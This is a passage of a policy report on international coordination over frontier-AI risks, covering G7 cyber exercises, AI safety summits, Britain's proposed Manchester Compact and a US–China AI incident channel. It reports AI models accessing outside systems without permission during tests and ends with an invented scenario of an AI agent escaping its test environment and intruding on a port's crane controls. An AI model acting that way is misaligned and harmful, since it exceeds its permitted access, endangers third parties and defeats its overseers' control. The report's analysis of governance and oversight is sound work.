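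The Cyber Expert Group had already run similar exercises. One took place on 17 April 2024, and the UK government's *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise in the financial sector* (2024) describes such rehearsals as routine. The group finished another on 18 May 2026, the day the finance ministers met in Paris. It simulated a large cyber-attack on all G7 members at once and involved finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). The group also adopted a long-term plan to hold exercises more often.

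On 16 October, after a meeting of G7 finance ministers and central bank governors in Bangkok, Katayama announced new tabletop exercises on AI risks. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) notes that no date had been set. Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026) reports that the ministers decided on the exercises at the meeting. The communiqué from France, which held the G7 presidency, was vaguer, saying that they had discussed how frontier AI affects cyber risk in finance and how to strengthen "collective preparedness". Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* treated this as only partial confirmation of the exercises.

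G7 finance ministries and central banks will hold joint exercises to test whether they can detect an attack, share information and respond together, and will then revise their instructions, according to InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026). The organisers may invite private banks, depending on the scenario. They probably should, because private companies run most of the payment systems and would be the first to notice an intruder. For comparison, about 5,000 experts from governments and industry took part in the EU's June exercise on rail and shipping networks, according to Digital Watch's *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks* (2026).

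Exercises address the weakness the auditors found in Britain's health service, which had a plan that nobody had tested. But they don't fix software, and officials who do well in an exercise may still hesitate when a real decision would cost a bank billions.

### The digital ministers' October statement

The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss the security of frontier AI. France published a chair's statement, which is the presidency's own account of a meeting and carries less weight than a declaration that every member adopts. The statement builds on the G7 (2026) declaration, which the ministers adopted in Paris on 29 May.

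*G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026), a detailed Japanese press account, describes the chair's statement on frontier AI safety from the G7 digital ministers' meeting. The ministers considered two kinds of risk. The first covers cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour by AI models that could end in a loss of human control. The second is deliberate misuse for cyber-attacks or for developing chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The ministers also discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before releasing a model.

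The statement also calls for G7 members to coordinate how they identify risks and incidents and share information about them. It proposes no new institution, and members would instead draw on existing work, including that of technical standards bodies, an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, and the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched during its G7 presidency in 2023. Under that process, developers voluntarily report on how they follow a code of conduct. Nineteen organisations did so in the first round in 2025 and 31 in the second.

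A further difficulty is that the G7 already has four groups that deal with parts of the problem:

| Group | Who is responsible | Related G7 work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Expert Group | Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors | The May exercise and the mapping of AI's cyber risks |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies | A list of what a record of an AI system's components should contain |
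| Digital and Technology Working Group | Digital ministries | The May declaration and the October statement |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign ministries | A promise in November to cooperate against North Korean cyber-attacks |

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) describes the component list in its declaration of 27 May. When someone finds a flaw in a component, an organisation can use the list to check whether its own AI systems contain that component. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2026), presented the declaration as a commitment to closer coordination between the national agencies.

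An AI model that started breaking into banks would concern all four groups at once. One option in the chair's statement is therefore a dedicated high-level group to coordinate them, including when a serious AI development moves fast and cuts across their fields, but the ministers did not decide to create it. The October statement is much more modest than what Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had described a month earlier. He said that he was talking to foreign counterparts about a new organisation for AI safety, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

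### Whether a capability can be a focusing event

Under Birkland's definition, the harm a focusing event reveals can be merely possible, and Mythos revealed such harm suddenly. It fits the other criteria less well because the potential harm was spread across everyone who uses software, and the public did not learn of it at the same time as those in charge, since Anthropic inevitably knew first.

There is fairly strong evidence that Mythos changed the agenda. Japanese officials named it as the reason for the May agreement on information sharing, and the leaders referred to recent developments in frontier AI when they gave the Cyber Expert Group its task in June. Months earlier, the group's work on AI had been limited to raising awareness.

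But Mythos was only one of the causes. The exercise in May followed an earlier one in 2024, and officials must have started planning it well before April. The American order in June gave the allies a more tangible reason to discuss AI at Evian, because they lost access to something. Real incidents followed during the summer. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026), which reports a warning from the chair of the Financial Stability Board, notes that models had targeted outside systems without permission in tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute. Libertad Digital's *Una oleada de ciberataques impulsados con inteligencia artificial sacude a Japón* (2026) links the October exercises to AI-driven attacks in Japan that had compromised millions of records and several public bodies.

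Mythos is therefore best described as a partial focusing event. It created an opportunity to get AI hacking onto the agenda, and later incidents helped prolong that opportunity, but it did not create one for adopting binding rules. Finance ministries could respond quickly because they already had an expert group and were used to rehearsing. But the G7 had no agreed proposal for limiting who may build or release such models, and its most powerful member saw them as a national advantage.

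That leaves nearly everything at the international level voluntary. No G7 agreement obliges a government to tell the others when a model breaks out of a test, or a company to let foreign institutes examine a model before release. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to EU authorities, but it gives the other G7 governments no right to be told about them. Access to American models depends on the US government and the companies. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, governments made another political promise, reaffirming a "common responsibility" for building safe and secure AI.

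The same is true of attacks by states. *G7 Foreign Chiefs Vow to Cooperate over N. Korea's Cyberattacks* (2026), published the next day, reports that the foreign ministers promised to work together against cyberattacks by North Korea, which several of their governments had blamed for WannaCry nine years earlier.

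## AI summits, the UN panel and Britain's G20 proposal

Governments began discussing the most severe risks of AI together in 2023. They have since held four AI summits, created a scientific panel and a forum at the United Nations, and taken the subject to the G20. Unlike the nuclear negotiators of 1986, they were not responding to an accident, and they disagreed about how serious the danger was. The summits have produced only soft law, and governments paid less and less attention to severe risks until late 2026.

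### Four summits

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called it after a year in which chatbots had improved quickly and prominent researchers had warned that AI could threaten humanity. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). The signatories accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to identify the risks together and to develop their own policies for dealing with them.

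*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* left much of the work to developers. It gave companies building unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. It also encouraged "context-appropriate" openness about how companies measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, a phrase open to many interpretations. This vagueness probably made it easier for the United States and China to sign the same text.

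At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risk, meaning levels of risk that a model should not exceed without adequate safeguards. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names the countries that agreed. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* cites help with building biological and chemical weapons as an example of severe risk. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) adds models that develop ways to evade human oversight. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

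An agreed threshold would have worked as a trigger for safeguards. For example, governments could have agreed that the risk is unacceptable if a model gives an untrained person enough help to make a dangerous pathogen. If testers then found that a model did this, its developer would have to add safeguards before releasing it, without governments first having to debate whether the risk was acceptable.

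The ministers wanted proposals for thresholds in time for the next summit, but governments had not agreed on any when they met in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to set their own thresholds. A developer therefore still decides where the limit lies and whether its model has crossed it, much as the state responsible for a nuclear accident is the first to judge whether it must warn others.

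France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and put much more emphasis on investment. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission presented a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that contained little about severe risks.

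The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, noted that the appetite for significant regulation appeared to have waned. It contrasted this with forecasts from the heads of the leading AI companies, who expected the technology to become far more powerful within a few years. The head of Google DeepMind, for instance, saw an even chance of AI with Einstein-level abilities by 2030.

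India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed its declaration, which concentrated on spreading access to AI, training people and using the technology for development. Security was one theme among several.

People in New Delhi still discussed severe risks, but often outside the main negotiations. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records a meeting on safety where officials and campaigners discussed how countries could coordinate. Nicolas Miailhe, founder of the group behind the event, said billions and maybe trillions of dollars were now driving the race to build more advanced AI.

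| Summit | Who endorsed the text | United States | China | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Identify the risks of frontier AI together |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Develop thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | Make AI inclusive and sustainable |
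| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Spread access to AI and its benefits |

The number of signatories roughly tripled while the promises on severe risks became weaker. The promises weakened partly because the government in Washington changed in January 2025, and partly because more countries joined. A country with no AI industry may reasonably worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about the risks of models it will never build. This concern was present from the start. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* mentions a $100 million fund, announced at Bletchley, to help African countries share in the benefits and to add 46 African languages to AI models.

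The lack of a disaster must have mattered too. Downs's account of fading attention fits the period from 2023 to 2025 quite well, even though the initial alarm came from forecasts rather than an event.

Only two of the four texts, the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, have both American and Chinese support. The Bletchley declaration was too vague to restrict either country, and the New Delhi declaration included little that was meant to restrict them. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

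### The safety report and the network of institutes

At Bletchley, governments also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. About 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate advisers. The writers review published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the available safeguards work. They point out where experts disagree, and they make no policy recommendations.

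An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The second edition has more on resilience, but the American government did not back it. Officials do use the report. In a 2025 letter to Parliament about the AI Security Institute, for instance, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited its warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. A shared scientific assessment makes it harder for governments to claim they did not know about the risks, though lack of knowledge was not what delayed action on reactors or banks.

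Britain and the United States announced national AI institutes around the time of the Bletchley meeting. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to launch an international network on the science of AI safety, as China Daily (2024) reported. The network's members, which are national AI institutes, first met in San Francisco that November.

To compare how they test AI, several of the institutes give the same model the same tasks, sometimes in different languages, and look for the reasons when their results differ. If a model refused a dangerous request in English but answered it in Japanese, a British team testing only in English would call it safe, and the Japanese team would catch the mistake. Thresholds of the kind that ministers promised in Seoul would need this work first, because a limit means little if Britain and Japan measure it differently.

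The word "safety" has disappeared from these bodies' names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and in December the network replaced the word with "measurement, evaluation and science". The new names probably helped keep the United States involved, and the technical work can continue under almost any name.

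The institutes have expertise but little power. Britain's is one of the best, yet it depends on companies for access to their models. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Countries attend the summits by invitation, so many had no say in them. In September 2024, UN members promised in a declaration, the Global Digital Compact, to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI that would be open to all. Leaders at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) had welcomed the talks on the compact. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025.

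The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or organisation. Every year they summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Their mandate excludes military uses, which include much of what the major powers fear from one another.

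The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The members include Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel covers a broader subject than the safety report, and its members have a mandate from nearly every region of the world. The safety report started more than two years earlier and can concentrate on the most capable models. The two duplicate a fair amount of work, but a government that distrusts a project with British origins may accept the same finding from the UN.

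The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a two-day annual meeting for governments, joined by companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Assembly scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. At the first session, the panel presents its findings, governments exchange views, and the two co-chairs write a summary. A session of this kind can record opinions but cannot produce commitments. The co-chairs are then supposed to look for "common understandings" that can inform a review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

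Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, see two risks for global AI governance. One is fragmentation, in which rival systems led by the G7 and by China split technical standards. The other is "hollowness", which they see as a risk for new mechanisms such as the UN panel. The American vote makes hollowness a real possibility. The panel can describe a risk accurately, but the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has already rejected its authority.

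Fragmentation looks just as likely. The meetings of summer 2026 revealed a growing divide between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). China wants the UN to be the main channel for setting AI standards, while Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, whose experts both Cold War blocs trusted in 1986.

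### How alarm returned in late 2026

Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July 2026. In September, members of Parliament questioned him about the dangers of AI after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 22 September that Burnham wanted to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chaired the G20 in 2027 and was presenting the country as an honest broker.

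Two events in late November made this plan much more urgent. A cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, forced some of its services offline. Then, on 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter on the growing risks, and Burnham published it the next day.

The letter is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI with little or no human involvement. Companies already use their models to write code, design experiments and analyse the results. If a new model does this work better than the last one, it speeds up the development of its successor, which can then do the same. The institute wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

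An invented example shows why this is hard for outside testers. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a new model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The first four models then take 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months to build. An institute that needs four months to test each model properly would keep up at first, but the fourth model would arrive before the institute had finished testing the third. Actual progress might be slower, since AI cannot speed up the construction of chip factories and power stations as easily as it can speed up programming.

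Longer testing would not solve everything either. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter's statement that nobody knows how to make sure a model always does what its developers intend. The institute also found no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. It concluded that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though it described itself as "highly uncertain".

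That judgement deserves weight because the institute has been testing frontier models since 2023, but part of its evidence comes from the companies. Faisal mentions OpenAI's estimate that its AI research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. This indicates heavy use, but not how much faster the research is going.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point and that there had been more AI-assisted cyber-attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Two days later his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

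The attack on the pensions ministry fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than Claude Mythos Preview does. It was sudden, it harmed a particular institution and the people who relied on it, and the public soon noticed. But it hit only one country, so it gave Washington and Beijing little reason to change policy. Investigators were still working when Burnham said that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools.

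The event and the proposal also concern different problems. An attacker who uses AI to break into a ministry is misusing a tool, which is little evidence of whether AI that improves itself would escape control. Better network security would help prevent such attacks but do little to keep self-improving AI under control. Kingdon's model helps explain why the two were combined, because Burnham had a proposal in September and the attack drew attention to it.

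### The four guardrails of the Manchester Compact

Burnham calls his proposed agreement the Manchester Compact, after the city where he will host the G20 leaders in November 2027. Its central principle is that humans must always keep control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
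2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, serving science and medicine and staying out of the hands of bad actors.

The second guardrail comes closest to the notification duties for reactor accidents and disease outbreaks, but so far it is less detailed. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. The British government has not said which incidents would count, who would have to be told or how soon. The word "quick" is no more precise than "forthwith" in the 1986 nuclear convention.

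Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as hospitals, power companies and water suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would impose tougher fines on firms that neglect security. It would also cover data centres. The bill does not yet cover government services, although the attack that drew so much attention was on a ministry. Burnham has promised only to review whether to include them.

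Independent checks would be the hardest guardrail to put into practice, because outside experts need access to a model, ideally before its release, and companies worry about leaks of their most valuable secrets. Burnham has asked companies to cooperate and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluations. He has also offered its expertise to other countries. These are sensible first steps, but a company can still refuse, as Anthropic reportedly did in September.

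### What the G20 had already agreed

Three months earlier, the G20 had taken a very different approach under the American presidency. As its innovation ministers gathered in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United States would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

The next day the G20 (2026) ministers said each country should write its own rules for emerging technologies and "preserve national sovereignty" over them, though it could still take part in talks with others. They repeated the sentence in an annex, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which favours investment in research, faster commercialisation and wider adoption. Under the principles, governments should apply their existing industry-specific rules where they can and write new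 ones only for problems those rules cannot handle.

The ministers did not mention loss of control, dangerous capabilities or AI incidents. On most of the guardrails, Britain would be starting almost from nothing:

| Guardrail | What it would probably take | Nearest passage in the ministers' statement |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Tests of whether people can correct or stop a model | General support for "secure and trustworthy" AI |
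| Openness and incident reports | A trigger, a deadline and contact points | Voluntary sharing of information about supply chains |
| Independent checks | Access to models for outside experts | Encouragement to "advance measurement science for AI" |
| Benefits without misuse | Safeguards against criminal and hostile use | Plans to use AI in health care and other public services |

The passage on measurement is the most promising for Britain, because the institutes' network already measures what models can do. A proposal that begins with common tests would be easier for Washington to accept than one that begins with a new regulator.

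The American position has serious arguments behind it. Hospitals, banks and carmakers face different problems, national regulators know their own industries, and a global rule written too early could be wrong and hard to change. Leaving rules to national regulators works well enough for a faulty medical device, which mostly harms patients in the country that approved it, but much less well for a model that could attack computers anywhere, because the country that saves money on safeguards does not bear all of the damage.

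Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that "all 20 countries" had agreed to the statement, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). China's agreement could not be assumed, since it rejected parts of a separate statement by the G20's finance ministers, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026).

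China's speech at Chapel Hill was much more favourable to global rules. Jiang Chenghua, its vice minister of commerce, called for a fair global governance system with broad consensus and for the UN to lead on standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). China could still sign the American text because a promise to respect sovereignty required it to give up nothing. Either country could later cite that promise to oppose any outside inspection of its companies.

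### From Miami to Manchester

The G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026. Yicai describes the Chapel Hill statement as preparation for that summit, so the leaders already have an agreed text that favours national rules, while the Manchester Compact has no such standing. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the summit, but the British government is offering them only "for discussion".

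Burnham wants agreement in 2027 and has acknowledged that the world cannot wait for the Manchester summit that November before acting. The timetable is tight for a forum that works by consensus. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and internal disagreements among the obstacles.

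In December, Krasodomski (2026) argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain could use its presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needed the support of the United States and China. He also co-wrote the Chatham House paper that urged governments to draft agreements before a crisis. American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, so an agreement without their governments would not cover the developers that matter most.

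If consensus fails, the obvious alternative would be a "coalition of the willing", the phrase used in Enikos' headline. Its members could agree on tests and a format for incident reports, and use both among themselves. They would also have a proposal ready if a serious accident changed minds in Washington or Beijing, which is how the IAEA's guidelines became useful in 1986. But the Soviet Union had helped write those guidelines, and China and the United States would find it harder to quickly adopt a text they had no part in drafting.

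## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China, the two governments whose support Britain needs most, agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither committed to reporting anything, so the agreement falls well short of the reporting duties that states accepted after Chernobyl and SARS.

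### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held one meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, which achieved little. The two governments took up the subject again two years later, when President Trump visited Beijing. During the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that keeping America's lead in AI was "of utmost importance" and that this lead was why China wanted to talk. The two sides were also planning a protocol to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed on talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

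Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, three days before President Xi arrived for a state visit. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal left out American export controls on AI chips, and Beijing did not at first say whether it accepted.

Public rhetoric in both countries was unfavorable to cooperation. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump had called fears of AI wiping out humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, while Chinese state-backed media had called similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive a scare tactic to help America win it. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that officials were holding their first AI dialogue even as Trump rejected guardrails in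 public.

The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). On Saturday, Xinhua published China's list of eight outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI was seventh on that list.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
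| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House said that both countries had agreed to use his term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese government used only "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a literal reader could argue that no "super intelligence" incident has ever happened, but American officials clearly don't mean it that way. The difference in terms will probably matter only if one side wants an excuse not to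 report an incident.

The gaps that the two texts share are more serious. Neither government defined an incident, named the office that would operate the channel or set a time for a reply. The September texts therefore do not make clear whether Washington should report to Beijing a case like the one in June, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal test. The model was American, the website belonged to a third country, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone's personal records had leaked.

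The Chinese list also includes a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The governments have not said whether they would use that arrangement or the AI channel to communicate about an accident with a military AI system.

When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the US–China dialogue was enough to govern AI globally, China's foreign ministry spokesman repeated that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

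### Bessent's speech and the talks in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said that it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against overestimating how far American and Chinese interests coincide.

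His description of the channel was narrower than the September wording. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) paraphrased him as saying that either government could swiftly alert the other to a serious incident involving *its own* models. Read strictly, this lets a country disclose an accident but gives a country under attack no agreed way to ask whether the other side's model is responsible. The second use may well be more urgent. A week after the speech, EconoTimes could still find no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as serious or what should happen after an alert.

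Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese account said that the two countries should always keep AI under human control.

Bessent then told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted this among the trip's main achievements. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that neither side had included the agreement in a written statement.

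Two years earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. Bessent's version covers far more decisions but is much vaguer. A human is "involved" whether an officer chooses a target or approves a list of 200 that a machine drew up a minute earlier.

As of early December, the United States and China had promised the channel but had not yet set it up. Neither government appears to have published rules for it or announced that it is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami, which gives them another chance to settle the details.

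### The hotline of 1963

People often compare the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, a link that, despite its name, was never a telephone. The United States and the Soviet Union set up that link because of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and the two countries came close to war.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Moscow and Washington travelled slowly. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a long letter proposing a settlement, and it took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full. A second letter with harsher terms arrived before President Kennedy had answered the first. The Soviet ambassador later recalled giving his coded telegrams to a Western Union bicycle messenger and hoping that he would not stop on the way. Khrushchev announced the final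 settlement over Radio Moscow because that was quicker than any diplomatic route.

The governments signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August. It worked like this:

1. An operator in one capital typed a message on a teleprinter, a kind of typewriter that sends text by wire. Each side wrote in its own language.
2. A machine encrypted the text with a random key on paper tape. Both ends had identical copies of the tape and used each stretch only once.
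3. The signal travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio link through Tangier served as a back-up.
4. The machine at the other end printed the text, and translators there worked on it before it went to the leader.

The designers preferred text to speech because live interpreters can make mistakes and angry or tired leaders can say something rash. Operators sent test messages every hour. The tests were necessary because a bulldozer in Denmark and a farmer's plough in Finland had both cut the cable. The countries later replaced the teleprinters and added satellite links, but they kept using written messages.

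American and Soviet leaders first used the line in earnest during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages in six days. The most instructive message was about the Liberty, an American spy ship that Israeli forces attacked by mistake. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet commanders nearby could easily have thought the United States was entering the war. President Johnson told Moscow where the planes were going and why.

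The same war exposed a basic flaw in the preparations. The line had been open for nearly four years, but Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, recalled that it ended at the Pentagon and that he had to get it connected to the White House on the first morning.

The United States and the Soviet Union later used the hotline during the India–Pakistan war of 1971, the Middle East war of 1973 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The exchange over Afghanistan shows that a reliable hotline does not ensure truthful messages. President Carter protested the invasion, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, which Carter considered a lie.

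The 1963 memorandum did not define an emergency either. Leaders could use the link whenever they saw fit, which was enough for a line between two people who could each start a nuclear war. But the memorandum specified the equipment, the cable routes and the languages, and it made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader. The public texts of 2026 contain no such provisions.

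The United States and the Soviet Union took on notification duties in a 1971 agreement, eight years after they set up their hotline. They promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war, and to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects. So countries can open a channel before they agree on which incidents require notice, though eight years would be a very long wait in AI.

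### American calls to Beijing

China and the United States have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. Officials usually have to arrange a call on the defence link beforehand, which makes it poorly suited to a sudden emergency.

| Event | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 1999: American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton tries to call President Jiang, who does not speak to him for about a week |
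| April 2001: an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | American officials spend hours trying to reach anybody senior |
| October 2020 and January 2021: American intelligence suggests that China fears an attack | General Mark Milley, the top American officer, calls his Chinese counterpart and reassures him |
| August 2022: Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | China cancels several sets of military talks |
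| February 2023: an American jet shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses a call from the US defence secretary |

Kurt Campbell, then Biden's adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that the hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room. The equipment worked, and people usually give two plausible explanations for the silence. One is that Chinese officers may not speak for their country in a crisis until the party leadership has decided what to say, which can take days. The other is that Beijing tends to treat contact as a reward for good behaviour. Some Chinese strategists also think that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China's coast, which they do not want.

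The Milley calls show that the lines can work, but the American side was offering reassurance and China had nothing to admit or concede. A call after a collision or a bombing puts a Chinese official under much more pressure, because whatever he says may commit his government.

### An invented incident

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment. It finds an unknown flaw in common software and uses it to enter several outside networks, including one that controls the cranes at a Chinese container port where naval ships sometimes dock.

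Engineers at the port notice the intruder at noon in Beijing, which is 11 p.m. in Washington. They trace it to an American data centre and stop the cranes as a precaution. The company discovers the escape at 1 a.m. Washington time and shuts the agent down ten minutes later. Its managers and lawyers talk until 3 a.m. before calling the government. Officials then argue for two hours about whether an intrusion that broke nothing is "serious". The alert goes out at 5 a.m., six hours after the engineers found the intruder.

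For those six hours, Chinese commanders know only that somebody in America has broken into the controls of a port their navy uses. During a dispute over Taiwan, they might reasonably suspect the start of an attack. Noticing the problem, the company's hesitation and the argument over the word "serious" took two hours each, so a faster line would not have helped. An agreed threshold would shorten the argument, and a domestic rule requiring companies to report escapes would shorten the hesitation.

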